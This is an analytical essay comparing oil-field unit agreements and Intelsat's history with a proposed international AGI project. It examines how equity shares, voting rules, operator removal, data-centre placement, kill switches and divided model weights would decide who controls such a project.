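The calculation also becomes unwieldy as the number of parties grows. Three parties can form seven groups, and ten can form 1,023. The partners would have to estimate what each group could achieve, even though most of the groups will never exist. The Shapley value is therefore more useful for identifying what the partners disagree about than for settling the disagreement. In the first case, they would at least know to argue about the developer's prospects alone, not about the price of chips.

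### Shares by use

Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which Forethought bases its proposal for AGI, avoided much of this by considering members' expected use instead of their contributions. It initially estimated each member's use of the satellites from international telephone traffic. The United States made the most international calls and started with 60.1 percent of the votes, according to Forethought.

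The formula still left room for bargaining over what to count. Domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres also counted, so calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico raised the American share.

An AI project could set shares by each country's spending on AI services or its use of computing time. The equivalent of the domestic calls would be the compute that developers use themselves. Tom's Hardware estimates that at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on serving paying customers, and at least 66 percent on training, research and internal use. Suppose American customers account for half of what customers use. If only customers count, the American share is 50 percent. If Anthropic's own use also counts as American, the share is:

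(13.5 + 66) / (27 + 66) = 85 percent

Use is much easier to measure than the value of a secret method, because the operator can meter it. But it is also easy to inflate, since an AI customer can run millions of pointless queries overnight. Intelsat was less exposed to this problem because its members already had telephone traffic before they had satellites, and few people would have made long-distance calls to raise their country's share. Members of an AI project would have less reason to inflate their use if they had to invest in proportion to their shares, because a larger share would also mean a larger bill.

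The bigger weakness is that how much a party uses doesn't reflect how much it contributes. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes machines that advanced chip factories need, but as a small country it would use little of the project's output. A formula based on use would give the Netherlands a small share, so it would have good reason to stay out. Intelsat had less of this problem because the United States, its largest user, also had the best satellite technology.

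### Shares by political bargain

The members could also bargain over shares instead of measuring contributions, as Forethought does in its draft treaty. The treaty sets aside 15 percent for the eight founders other than the United States, an average of just under 2 percent each. That is very little for countries that supply essential chipmaking equipment, compared with the 32 percent that a supplier with a credible threat gets in the invented example.

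Besides withholding chips, those countries could ban their citizens from working on American AI projects or close their markets to American AI products. Forethought thinks such threats would become more plausible if governments believed AGI was near, because a country left out might fear losing all its power. It also argues that the threats needn't be very credible, since the United States would give up little by keeping control of most decisions. The same reasoning suggests the allies could ask for more if their threats were strong.

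Countries outside the project that stop training frontier models would share their 10 percent of the equity, with half divided equally and half by population. If 150 countries qualified, each would get about 0.03 percent of the equity from the first half, and a country with a tenth of their combined population would get another 0.5 percent from the second. This rewards countries for not competing, whether or not they could have competed well. It would be similar to an oil unit paying neighbours not to drill.

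Bargaining over shares can be quick because nobody has to audit a data centre or test a secret method. But the shares then depend on each member's bargaining power at signing. A member whose position later improves will want to renegotiate, and it will have no formula to show that it deserves more.

### Is it too late to agree in advance?

Oil companies find it easiest to agree before anyone has found oil. Bostrom made a similar case for AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. While nobody knows which project will win, each has a selfish reason to agree to share the gains, because it will probably lose. As the leader gets closer to winning, it has less to gain from sharing. Bostrom also saw reasons to wait. Few people took superintelligence seriously at the time, which made a formal worldwide agreement unlikely, and early collaboration might have made progress faster and less safe.

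He suggested that an AI company could promise to share with all of humanity any profits above a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year. O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues developed the idea in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). A company would commit to giving away a set share of its profits if they ever reached an extreme level, for example 1 percent of the world's economic output. The promise costs little while such profits are improbable.

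Suppose a company promises to give away half of its annual profits above $1 trillion. If it earns $3 trillion, it pays $1 trillion. A company with a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning that much gives up $1 billion a year on average, and one with a 10 percent chance gives up $100 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was only $33 billion, so profits on that scale are still far off. But investors who value a company at over a trillion dollars presumably give more weight to enormous profits than anyone did in 2014, so they would object more to giving them away.

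The Windfall Clause shares gains with the public rather than between partners, so it doesn't require valuing anyone's contribution. Rival developers could adapt it by promising each other part of any windfall. Each would then have a small stake in the others' success before they pooled any staff or chips. To remove the incentive to race, the stakes would have to be large, as they are in an oil-field unit, and it is harder to get developers to promise a large share.

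Most countries and companies no longer have this kind of ignorance about their prospects. The Netherlands and Japan know that they won't build the leading model by themselves, while the United States knows that one of its companies might. An agreement between governments would therefore be a bargain between unequal parties from the start.

The leading developers know less about their own prospects. OpenAI's quarterly revenue had always been higher than Anthropic's until the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic earned $11.5 billion and OpenAI $6.7 billion. Revenue doesn't measure how close a company is to AGI, but a change that fast should make both companies less sure of their positions. They could still plausibly agree on equal shares, much as oil companies divide unexplored land by acreage. They would lose that chance if one of them made a breakthrough and kept it secret, because that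 company would then refuse an equal split while the other still thought it was fair.

### Recalculating the shares after a merger

The partners could also begin with rough shares and correct them later, as many offshore oil units do. But those units can re-estimate the oil originally in place, and a joint AI project would have no fixed quantity like that. Once engineers from two companies have rewritten each other's code and trained a new model together, nobody could say how much of the model came from each company. Anthropic already runs its compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides the pool between training, research and customers. Tracing ideas through a merged research team would be much harder than tracing compute.

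The partners could archive their weights, code and research notes on the day they joined. If they later disagreed about a method's value, an independent expert could train small models with and without it. This comparison would show whether the method worked, but not whether the other partner would have discovered it a month later. A developer's staff might also hold back ideas before the merger if they expected to get credit for them afterwards.

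Each year the operator could easily record the money, chips and electricity that every member supplied. The project could therefore fix one part of the equity at the start, for models, methods and staff, and adjust the rest in proportion to these later contributions. Suppose the fixed part is 40 percent of the equity and a developer holds half of it, or 20 percent of the project. If the developer also supplies 30 percent of the later contributions, it gets 30 percent of the remaining 60 percent, for a total of 38 percent. If its share of later contributions falls to 10 percent, its total falls to 26 percent.

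This means the partners must make the hardest valuation on the first day, when they know least about what their secrets are worth. It would also favour wealthy members as training runs got more expensive. A developer that had contributed most of the original ideas might object that the fixed part was too small, and the members would have to negotiate its weight as well.

Intelsat shows that members can renegotiate politically agreed terms. The United States got favourable interim terms in 1964 in return for a promise to negotiate permanent ones later. Those talks began in 1969, and the new agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent however much the country used the satellites.

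Forethought's draft treaty copies this approach. It is an interim arrangement that members would have to replace within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But the United States gave up its dominance of a satellite network, a loss it could tolerate. Five years after AGI, the members might be asking it to give up its majority in the most powerful technology in the world. Smaller members that accept a low share now in the hope of a better one later would be relying on American goodwill when they had the least to bargain with.

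## Who controls the operator of an oil unit?

Once the partners in an oil unit have settled their shares, they choose one company to operate their wells, usually one that owns part of the field. That company hires the crews, keeps the accounts and soon knows more about the reservoir than anyone else. The other owners can vote on its plans, audit its books and, in principle, replace it. How effective these powers are depends on the voting rules and on who enforces them.

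### Choosing the operator

The largest owner usually proposes the unit and usually becomes its operator, according to Stroud's *Unit Operating Agreements From a Non-Operator Viewpoint*. It wants the role to protect its large stake, but also for other reasons. The most common international model contract, from 2002, puts the operator in "exclusive charge" of joint operations and lets it decide how many people to employ, whom to hire and what to pay them. Depending on the accounting terms, the operator can also pass some of its head-office costs on to its partners.

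Companies are therefore reluctant to give up the role of operator, according to Weaver and Asmus, and forming a unit doesn't usually oblige them to. When a reservoir crosses two blocks that already have operators, the choice between them is one of the main issues in the talks. The Prudhoe Bay owners avoided that choice for 23 years by having two operators.

Some governments set criteria for choosing the operator. Ecuador's 2002 model contract gave a company first claim to operate a shared reservoir if it had discovered the oil, if more than half of the reserves lay in its area, or if its plan would develop the field soonest and most efficiently. Different companies can each meet one of these conditions, so the criteria don't always identify a single operator.

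### What the operator may do alone

The US government publishes a model agreement for units on federal land where nobody has yet proved there is oil. The version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2002) gives the operator the exclusive right to explore for, produce, store and distribute the unit's oil and gas. It also requires the operator to start a test well within six months, at a site the Bureau of Land Management approves. If that well finds too little oil to pay for itself, the operator must normally keep drilling, one well at a time, with no more than six months between wells.

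Offshore, the operator must work from a plan that the regulator has approved. Under BSEE's *Model Unit Agreement for Exploration, Development, and Production Units*, each plan has an expiry date, and the operator must normally submit the next plan at least 60 days before it.

The partners generally vote on large expenses and new wells, as in the New Mexico unit. The international model contract leaves the partners to fill in the percentage of shares and the number of separate companies that must support a proposal. Requiring more than one company's support can stop a large owner from deciding everything alone.

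Companies in a unit that covers two blocks can vote individually or as one group per block. At least eight of the 11 unit agreements that Weaver and Asmus examined used individual votes, which let companies from both blocks form a majority together. Owners on the smaller side may insist that major decisions need a larger majority, or the support of at least one independent company from each side.

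Rules that protect small owners can end up protecting the operator. Stroud describes a unit in Oklahoma where auditors for the other owners disputed roughly $30,000 of the operator's accounting. The owners voted separately on 47 claims. The operator had enough votes to defeat any claim, but the contract required at least two companies to vote against it. A company with less than 0.02 percent of the votes joined the operator every time, so all 47 claims failed. On 40 of the ballots, those two companies were the only ones to vote against the claim.

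Some of the claims may have been wrong, but the operator was voting on whether its own bills were correct. Stroud, who worked for Forest Oil, suggested sending such disputes to independent accountants. He wrote that owners often vote for whatever helps their immediate finances, whether or not the auditors are right.

### Neither profit nor loss

The usual principle is that a company should neither profit nor lose by serving as operator. It earns its money as an owner, from its share of the oil, and its partners reimburse it for their shares of what it spends on the unit.

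A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose an operator owns 45 percent of a unit and adds $1 million to the bill for work that cost it nothing. It pays $450,000 of the charge itself and collects $550,000 from the others. In general:

operator's gain = (1 − its share) × overcharge

An operator with 5 percent would gain $950,000, which is another reason to give the job to the largest owner. Paying the operator too little also causes trouble. If it had to cover $1 million of maintenance alone but received only 45 percent of the benefit, it would skip some repairs that were worth making.

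Actual costs are easy to identify for a crew that works only on the unit, but harder for a district office that serves several fields or for the operator's headquarters. Stroud reports a trend towards covering the costs of both with a fixed charge per well. If that charge exceeded the real cost by $100 a month, a unit with 300 wells would pay its operator an extra $360,000 a year. An operator that owned 45 percent of the unit would collect $198,000 of that from its partners, and it would have a small incentive to keep poor wells open.

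Over the life of a very large unit, the other owners can pay several million dollars in these indirect charges. Stroud thought the charges shouldn't exceed actual costs, but he conceded that the operator of a voluntary unit could ask for the industry's going rate and that its partners would pay it to get into the unit. In practice, whether charges are limited to actual costs depends partly on bargaining.

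The other owners may audit the accounts no more than once a year. Many contracts also let the operator charge them, without limit, for gathering information it doesn't ordinarily provide. Stroud argued that owners should pay only for copying and postage when the data already exist. An owner can usually withdraw, but it must assign its oil rights and equipment to the remaining owners and gets back only the estimated salvage value of its share of the equipment. Withdrawing early in the life of a good field would mean giving away most of what it owned.

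Operating agreements also commonly require the operator to compensate its partners for losses only if it caused them through gross negligence or wilful misconduct. If an honest mistake ruins a $10 million well, the owners split the loss in proportion to their shares, so an operator with a 45 percent share bears $4.5 million. A company that had to cover the full $10 million, without earning a fee for the risk, would probably refuse the job. The disadvantage is that the other owners would also pay their $5.5 million if the operator had been careless in an ordinary way. Their main remedy against an operator that is merely bad at its job is to replace it.

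### Removing the operator

The federal onshore form allows the owners to remove an operator "upon default or failure in the performance of its duties or obligations hereunder". Removal takes "the same percentage vote" as choosing a new operator, and the unit operating agreement sets that percentage. BSEE's offshore form doesn't require a default. Its standard option is a vote by a majority of the working interests, which the owners can measure by acreage or by the oil originally in place, but they can instead refer to a rule in their own operating agreement.

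An operator that is slow or expensive isn't necessarily in default, so the onshore wording gives it more protection. This can be reasonable, because a partner may want to remove a competent operator just to take over the job. But the owners may then have to prove a breach using records that the operator keeps.

The voting rule can matter even more. Suppose company A operates a unit and owns 45 percent of it, while B owns 30 percent, C 15 percent and D 10 percent. Each company votes in proportion to its share.

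| Rule for removing A | Votes needed, as a percentage of the unit | Can the others remove A? |
|---|---|---|
| 65 percent of all votes | 65 | No, they have only 55 |
| A majority of all votes | More than 50 | Yes, if B, C and D all agree |
| 65 percent of the votes, leaving out A's | 35.75 | Yes, if B and either C or D agree |

Under the first rule, A remains the operator even if every other owner wants to remove it. The same is true of any operator with more than 35 percent, and many could own that much, since the largest owner usually operates the unit. A contract can therefore appear to give the other owners a right to remove the operator when they could never use it.

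Leaving out A's votes fixes this but makes B much more powerful. C and D have only 25 percent between them, so they can't remove A without B's support. A could remain operator by satisfying B alone, perhaps by drilling first on B's land.

The owners also have to leave out A's votes when they choose a successor. If a new operator needs 65 percent of all votes, A can reject every candidate with its 45 percent, even after losing the vote on its removal. Offshore, if the owners haven't designated a successor within 60 days, the regulator may appoint another owner or end the unit. On federal land onshore, the Bureau of Land Management may end the unit if the owners fail to find a qualified successor. The threat of ending the unit puts as much pressure on the other owners as on A, because without the unit they could all go back to racing each other for the oil.

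A removed operator keeps its share of the oil. The onshore form requires it to hand over the wells and equipment it used for the unit. The offshore form's handover clause also includes records, but covers only what the partners own jointly. Neither clause mentions staff. The field crew works for the operator, so the people who know the reservoir best may leave with it, and a successor would have to hire them or learn the field again. Under the onshore form, the owners are jointly responsible for the work until a successor takes over, and must appoint a common agent to represent them.

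An operator can also resign, with six months' notice onshore or 60 days' offshore, but it must first leave the wells in an acceptable condition unless a successor takes over. Under BSEE's form, an operator that resigns or is removed remains liable for its earlier failures, so it can't avoid paying for neglected wells by quitting.

### When too many owners can say no

Owners can use the votes that protect them from a bad operator to block a good plan. The contract can't cover every change in prices or geology, so the owners have to keep agreeing on new plans, and anyone with a veto can refuse or ask for payment for their consent. Mohan and Goorha warn that this anticommons problem can make a unit do worse than a drilling race.

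The number of vetoes matters, as an invented example shows. Suppose a field is worth $60 million if the leaseholders race. As a unit it is worth $100 million if the owners approve a water-injection project and $50 million if they don't. Every owner has a veto, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of approving the project. The chance that they all approve is 0.9ⁿ, where n is the number of owners, so the unit is worth on average:

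50 + 50 × 0.9ⁿ million dollars

| Owners with a veto | Chance that all approve | Average value of the unit | Value if they race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | $80 million | $60 million |
| 10 | 35% | $67 million | $60 million |
| 20 | 12% | $56 million | $60 million |

With 16 or more owners, racing would be better than joining a unit. Mohan and Goorha suggest that this kind of failure explains why companies are so often reluctant to join units.

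The example is deliberately unfavourable to units. Most units don't give every owner a veto, and owners whose cost and output shares match generally want the same plan, so their votes aren't independent. The argument fits best where a contract requires unanimity or, as at Prudhoe Bay, gives the owners conflicting interests. It also depends on the owners failing to buy one another's consent. Mohan and Goorha's theoretical comparison shows that a unit can be worse than a race, but not how many real units are.

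Even so, owners can't fully protect themselves from both a dominant operator and deadlock. If a few large companies can approve everything, the operator and one ally may run the field as they like, but if small companies can block decisions, work on the field may stall. Stroud, though wary of powerful operators, also advised other owners to avoid a voting threshold so high that a small owner could veto a proposal.

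### Zama: the state as partner and referee

American regulators approve operators and can break a deadlock, but they don't own any of the companies involved. The Mexican government owns Pemex, one of the companies at the Zama field off Mexico's coast. The American company Talos Energy led the discovery there in 2017. Appraisal later proved that the reservoir extended into a neighbouring block belonging to Pemex, according to Offshore's *Zama oilfield planning focus switched to FPSO development* (2026). The two sides had to form a unit, and in 2021 the government named Pemex as operator.

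The final shares are 50.4 percent for Pemex, 32.22 percent for Britain's Harbour Energy and 17.35 percent for Talos Mexico, according to Onsat's *Harbour Assumes Operatorship of Zama Project offshore Mexico*. Talos owned about half of Talos Mexico at the end of 2025, and the Mexican conglomerate Grupo Carso had agreed to raise its stake in that company from 49.9 to 80 percent. Talos's indirect share of the field it discovered was therefore about 8.7 percent, and would fall to about 3.5 percent after the sale.

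Ecuador's criteria wouldn't have settled who should operate Zama, because Talos found the oil but Pemex had slightly more than half of it, if the shares reflect the reserves. Under a simple-majority rule like the one in BSEE's form, the private partners couldn't have removed Pemex with their combined 49.6 percent, but they could have if Pemex's share had been one point lower. One point is also about 7.5 million barrels, since the field holds an estimated 750 million. A government that owns one of the partners can gain both oil and control from a small change in the estimated shares, so the other partners have reason to doubt its neutrality even if it acts fairly.

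On 31 December 2025, Harbour announced that it had taken over from Pemex as operator of the field, with the agreement of Pemex, Carso and Talos (Bora, 2025, *UK’s Harbour Energy named operator of Mexico’s Zama oilfield*). Accounts differ on who made the decision. Offshore Engineer's *Harbour Energy Takes Operatorship of Zama Field Offshore Mexico* says the partners agreed on the appointment and the energy ministry then approved it. Offshore calls it the government's decision, which Pemex and Talos endorsed. The difference may not matter much, because the government owns the majority partner. Either way, the private companies could hardly have replaced Pemex without the state's consent.

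Pemex keeps some influence through its 50.4 percent share, and all the partners may place key people in Harbour's project team. The international model contract leaves hiring to the operator, so this arrangement gives the partners an unusually close view of Harbour's work. It might also make a later change of operator easier, because some people who know the project would already work for the other owners.

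The partners soon changed the design. In 2023 Mexico's oil regulator had approved a plan for two fixed platforms, 46 wells and a pipeline to shore. By March 2026 the partners had switched to a floating production vessel, which would let them develop the field in phases and spend less at the start. Harbour wasn't solely responsible for the change, because the partners had been discussing improvements since early 2025, when engineers finished work on the old plan.

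Harbour was still the operator in July 2026, when it was looking for contractors to design the vessel. According to Offshore's *Harbour Energy launches international tender for Zama field FPSO*, the partners expected to make their final investment decision in late 2026 or 2027, nine or ten years after the discovery. The partners also had to appraise the field, form the unit and redesign the project, so the state's double role doesn't explain all of that delay.

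Governments elsewhere also have wide powers over units. A British model licence from 1999 let the minister give companies any directions he thought fit about a field that crossed into another country's waters. Weaver and Asmus found little sign that this power worried investors, which they credited to Britain's long tradition of the rule of law. It probably also helped that Britain had by then sold its national oil company, so the minister had no state company to favour.

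Weaver and Asmus recommend that governments let an expert agency approve unit agreements within a fixed time and require arbitration if the companies can't agree. At a field like Zama, the arbitrator would need to be independent of the government as well as the companies.

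## Who would control the operator of a joint AI project?

The private partners at Zama had little control over who operated their field, because the state owned the majority partner. Members of a joint AI project could end up with similarly little control, depending on whom they chose as operator. The three main candidates are the leading developer under contract, a government body, and a new company that the members own together.

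### Three candidates

A leading developer could start work soonest, because it already has the researchers, the code and the experience of large training runs. Forethought's plan would contract the work to such a developer. The members could later vote to give a private company the project's intellectual property and the right to commercialise it. The contractor would have good reason to lobby for that vote, and to steer its work towards products it hoped to sell.

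A government body would have no products to sell, and Forethought thinks more government involvement could improve security. But it worries that bureaucracy could let competitors catch up, or lead to mistakes that end in an AI takeover. Some of the best American researchers might not want to work for a government project. Governments would also start further behind than they did with satellites. According to Forethought, the Pentagon and NASA developed much of the early satellite technology, whereas private companies lead AI development and own almost all the specialised chips. If one member owned the body, the others would have to supervise part of a foreign government.

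The staff of a jointly owned company would work for all the members, but the company would have to recruit them from existing developers, which would take time and might not succeed. Its owners could also block one another's plans, as the owners of an oil unit sometimes do.

A private company managed Intelsat at first, and Intelsat's own staff later took over, so its history offers evidence about two of these options.

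### COMSAT's two jobs

Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT, in 1962. Half of its shares went to telephone and telegraph carriers and half to the public. Each group had six seats on the board, and the US president appointed three more directors. A US Senate report describes COMSAT as a publicly traded company with no government ownership.

Two years later COMSAT took on two jobs at Intelsat. It represented the United States, holding the American investment and casting the American votes, and it managed the satellite system for all the members. The United States had 61.0 percent of the votes, according to the treaty text, the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Forethought gives 60.1 percent, but the members' shares add up to 100 only with the treaty's figure. Britain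 came next with 8.4 percent, followed by France and West Germany with 6.1 percent each.

An ordinary decision needed a majority of the votes cast, so COMSAT could win alone. The treaty set a higher bar for 14 kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts, launches and the price of using the system. The members in favour needed at least 12.5 points more than the largest member held:

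votes needed = 61.0 + 12.5 = 73.5 percent

Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 percent of the vote between them, so even with their support COMSAT needed at least 4 points from Europe. If the members hadn't agreed after 60 days, the support COMSAT needed from other members fell to 8.5 points for some early decisions, exactly what those three countries held. The Europeans could therefore delay a satellite or a launch but not block it permanently.

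New members diluted everyone's share, but the treaty limited newcomers to 17 percent in total. The American share could therefore never fall below:

61.0 × 0.83 = 50.6 percent

Forethought gives this floor as 50.5 percent. With a starting share of 60.1 percent, the floor would have been 49.9 percent, and the United States could have lost its majority. Full dilution would also have cut the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan to 7.1 percent, so COMSAT would have needed a partner besides these three even to reach the lower margin.

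COMSAT's two jobs created an obvious conflict of interest, because it held most of the votes on the committee that supervised it. The treaty limited the damage in several ways:

- COMSAT's pay as manager was one of the 14 protected decisions, and the 60-day exception didn't apply to it.
- The committee had to approve any contract above $500,000.
- Committee members could inspect COMSAT's accounts at any reasonable time.
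- Members could nominate technicians to help assess designs.
- Contractors normally had to disclose inventions from their work, and every member could use them in the satellite system without paying royalties.

COMSAT also paid 61 percent of the system's costs, so an overcharge of $1 million would have gained it only $390,000 from the other members. The other members were much better protected than those in Stroud's Oklahoma unit, where the operator needed only one tiny ally to defeat every complaint about its accounts.

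Forethought reports that members made most decisions unanimously. COMSAT may have compromised, or the other members may have seen little point in opposing one with 61 percent of the votes.

The members also could not dismiss COMSAT, because the treaty named it as manager and contained no procedure for replacing it. According to *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969), COMSAT signed the standard agreements for satellite capacity with users on Intelsat's behalf. When COMSAT needed capacity for American traffic, it could in principle be on both sides of the agreement, though the price per unit was one of the protected decisions.

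The American government did not simply control COMSAT either. In *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State*, Chayes wrote that most of Congress wanted as little State Department involvement as possible. He suggested that the State and Defense Departments might approach COMSAT together. Other members may sometimes have been unsure whether they were negotiating with a government or a business.

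### How Intelsat replaced its manager

In October 1967, before the talks on permanent terms began, the United States proposed keeping COMSAT as manager "at least for the present", according to *INTELSAT Conference Issues*. The members were supposed to bring the permanent terms into force by January 1970 but didn't do so until February 1973. The interim treaty remained in force until then, so COMSAT stayed in charge for three more years.

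The founding text of the permanent organisation, INTELSAT (1971), divided any votes above the 40 percent cap equally among the other board members. A substantive decision needed the support of either four members with two-thirds of the votes or all but three members, regardless of their share of the votes. The United States had therefore lost both its majority and its automatic veto, and on a board of 20, the other 17 members could overrule it and two allies.

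COMSAT continued as technical manager under a six-year contract that ended in February 1979. The agreement required a new chief executive, the director general, to take office by the end of 1976, so that he would supervise COMSAT for about two years before its contract ended. The board could dismiss him for cause without asking anyone else. He had to contract out technical work wherever practicable, either to companies of various nationalities or to "an international corporation owned and controlled by INTELSAT".

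Members can replace a dominant manager, as Intelsat's did, but the conditions there were unusually favourable. The United States cared most about the type of satellite, and the members settled that early, while it still had a majority, so losing influence later mattered less to it. In an AI project, the most important decisions might come last, when the models are most capable.

COMSAT was also easier to replace than an AI developer would be, because it had hired other companies to develop the technology, and much of the expertise stayed with them when its contract ended. An AI developer working as operator would both manage the project and invent its methods, so the members would depend on it much more.

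### Votes in Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's plan avoids one of COMSAT's conflicts of interest by giving votes only to countries. A company could buy equity or win the development contract, but it couldn't vote on its own work.

Voting power is proportional to equity, so the United States, with 52 percent, could make any ordinary decision alone. The other founders together hold 15 percent, outside countries that accept the rules (countries "in good standing") hold 10 percent, and the remaining 23 percent is for sale.

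In the summary of the plan, a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The draft treaty leaves out the founders' test and requires only two-thirds of the votes. This matters a great deal, because equity that companies own has no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, only 77 percentage points of equity would carry votes, and the American share of the vote would be:

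52 / 77 = 67.5 percent

That is just over two-thirds, so the United States could make every major decision alone. If unsold equity carries votes, this would happen only after companies had bought at least 22 of the 23 points, which the project would sell in stages. If unsold equity has no votes either, the United States would start with 67.5 percent of the votes on the first day.

The countries in good standing might not vote either. The draft treaty lists influence over the project's decisions as a benefit for members, and those countries aren't members. The possible results are:

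| Who buys the 23 percent | Do countries in good standing vote? | American share of votes | Could the US make major decisions alone under the draft treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 52% | No |
| Countries | No | 58% | No |
| Companies, or nobody yet | Yes | 67.5% | Yes |
| Companies, or nobody yet | No | 78% | Yes |

Major decisions include the choice of developer, the release of a model and changes to the treaty itself. A country that could make these decisions alone could remove the treaty's protections for its partners. Forethought presumably doesn't intend this, since it promises "meaningful constraints on US power" over the most important decisions. The treaty could prevent it by requiring approval from holders of two-thirds of all equity, including non-voting equity. The United States would then always need almost 15 percentage points of equity from other countries.

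Intelsat's margin rule would also work. A major decision would need 12.5 percentage points more of the vote than the largest member held. If the United States held 67.5 percent, it would need 80 percent, so it would still have to persuade countries holding 12.5 of the remaining 32.5 points.

Restoring the founders' test would give the allies the most power. Two-thirds of nine founders is six, so the United States would need five other votes. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand are close intelligence partners of the United States and might often support it. Even with their votes, it would need one of the four founders from the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Germany. Those four could block any major decision by voting together, although all eight allies together hold only 15 percent of the equity.

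The other countries together would have at most 48 percent of the votes, so they couldn't overrule the United States. The draft's list of major decisions omits the budget, the size of training runs and the operator's pay. If those counted as ordinary decisions, the United States could make them alone, whereas Intelsat required allied support for both the budget and the manager's pay.

Forethought's plan would also give small members less of a voice, because only countries with more than 1 percent of the investment would sit on the board. Intelsat's interim treaty set a higher minimum of 1.5 percent, but it let smaller members combine their shares and send one representative. Forethought's plan doesn't mention this option.

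### Could the members remove an AI operator?

Choosing a developer is a major decision under the draft treaty, but the treaty doesn't say whether dismissing one is too. If it is, dismissal would need a two-thirds vote, which the allies couldn't reach without the United States. An American contractor that satisfied the United States would then be as secure as an oil operator that votes on its own removal, even though the contractor had no votes itself. If dismissal is an ordinary decision, the United States could remove a contractor alone, but the allies still couldn't remove one without its support.

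A fixed end date for the operator's contract would help the allies. Suppose the contract lasted three years and renewal required two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders. Any four founders could then block renewal. The members would also need a rule for short extensions, or a disagreement could leave the project without an operator.

Even with the right to dismiss an operator, the members might not be able to afford it. Unlike an oil operator, an AI operator could leave with much of what makes the project valuable:

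| What a successor needs | After an oil operator leaves | After an AI developer leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The main asset | The reservoir stays in the ground | The members can keep the weights, but the developer may have a copy |
| Equipment | Wells stay in place | Data centres stay, if the project owns or controls them |
| Records | The contract can require a handover | The contract can require code and research notes, but staff may not have written everything down |
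| Staff | The crew may leave, but others can learn the field | Researchers may leave together, and few others could replace them |

The members would sensibly replace the operator only if the harm they expected from keeping it was greater than the cost of the change:

yearly harm × years remaining > cost of replacement

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an oil unit earns $200 million a year and has 20 years left. Changing operators would stop work for a month and cost about $17 million. Spread over 20 years, that is about $830,000 a year, or 0.4 percent of the unit's earnings, and the owners should tolerate at most that much harm from the operator each year. Now suppose an AI project earns $100 billion a year and has five years left, but would lose nine months of work, worth $75 billion, if it changed developers. Its members should tolerate up to $15 billion of harm a year, or 15 percent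 of its earnings. An operator that understood this calculation would know how much harm it could do before the members replaced it.

The calculation also leaves out the risk that a dismissed developer keeps a copy of the weights. Forethought's limit on large training runs wouldn't prevent this, because the developer could use the copy without training a new model. The members could make the developer work only in data centres that they control and let outside inspectors check what leaves. They could also punish theft in court, but a court order wouldn't reliably recover every copy.

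Hiring two developers, which the draft treaty allows, would make it cheaper to replace one of them. If the second developer already knew the code and the switch took three months instead of nine, the switch would cost $25 billion. The members would then have reason to act once the harm exceeded $5 billion a year. But more people would know the project's secrets, and the members would have to pay for some duplicated work.

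A jointly owned company would be easier to control, since the members could dismiss its chief executive and keep its staff, code and data centres. The staff could still leave if they sided with the chief executive. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The members would therefore need the confidence of the senior researchers as well as enough votes to dismiss the chief executive.

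If the operator were a government body, control would depend mostly on who owned it. If the United States owned it, the other members could complain about its director but couldn't replace him. A body owned by several governments would be much like the jointly owned company, probably with stricter rules on hiring and pay.

The most promising arrangement would probably combine two of these options, as Intelsat did. A developer could start the work under a contract with a fixed end date while the members built their own company. Technicians from member countries could work inside the developer from the start, as Intelsat's technicians did when assessing designs. Before the contract ended, the company would need to hire enough of the developer's staff to continue the work.

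The handover could take too long. Intelsat's members allowed six years for theirs, after more than eight years under the interim treaty. If AI progressed quickly, the contractor might build AGI before its replacement was ready. The AI project's members should therefore begin the handover as soon as the project starts, although it would then need some of the same staff as the research.

### Data centres, shutdown powers and divided weights

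The operator's home country could also take over the project by force of law or by seizing the buildings. Forethought's safeguards are mainly meant to stop the United States from doing this once the project has developed AGI.

The draft treaty puts half of the project's compute on American territory and the other half in "a Founding Member country or countries". That wording doesn't strictly exclude the United States, but Forethought's summary makes clear that the second half is meant to be elsewhere. If the United States seized the compute on its own territory, it would have only half of the project's total. That would be a real disadvantage, but the seizure might still be worthwhile if half was enough to run the most capable model in the world.

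Forethought also wants the leaders of every founding country to have access to "kill switches" for the data centres. The plan doesn't specify whether one leader could shut down the project alone or several would have to agree. If any of the nine could do it alone, a small country would have a strong defence against an American takeover, but it would also have a way to threaten everyone else.

Suppose each leader has a 2 percent chance per year of shutting down the project for a bad reason, such as winning a trade dispute. If the chances are independent, the risk that at least one of them does so is:

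1 − 0.98⁹ = 17 percent a year

If a shutdown required two founders to agree, and each still had a 2 percent chance of wanting a bad one, the risk that two or more would want one in the same year would fall to about 1 percent. Any two allies could still order a shutdown in response to an American takeover. Alternatively, each country could be allowed to shut down only the data centres on its own territory. Washington would probably find this easier to accept, but the other founders would then be unable to shut down the American half.

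As a final safeguard, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, if this proves technically feasible. Unlocking the weights would require six of the nine founders to agree. Each founder would count equally, whatever its equity, so the United States couldn't unlock a model alone with its 52 percent. But six allies could unlock one without the United States, so it would probably demand a veto.

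Dividing the weights also protects a finished model better in storage, while the members are deciding whether to begin using it, than in daily use. The operator needs a working model to train it, test it and serve customers. Once the founders have unlocked it for these purposes, they depend on inspectors and the operator's staff to prevent other uses.

The draft treaty includes the division of compute, but not the shutdown powers or the divided weights. Without them, the allies would have an agreement to share control but few means of enforcing it. In its earlier report on Intelsat, Forethought left open whether anyone could enforce the members' commitments after one member gained a decisive advantage over the rest.

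### Would one project concentrate power?

The most serious objection to a joint project is that it would give one organisation control of the world's most powerful technology. With several competing developers, a company or government that misused its AI would face others with similar systems. A single project would have no equal, so whoever captured it would face much less resistance. In comparing an international project with well-regulated private development, Forethought lists concentration of power among its main hesitations about the international project.

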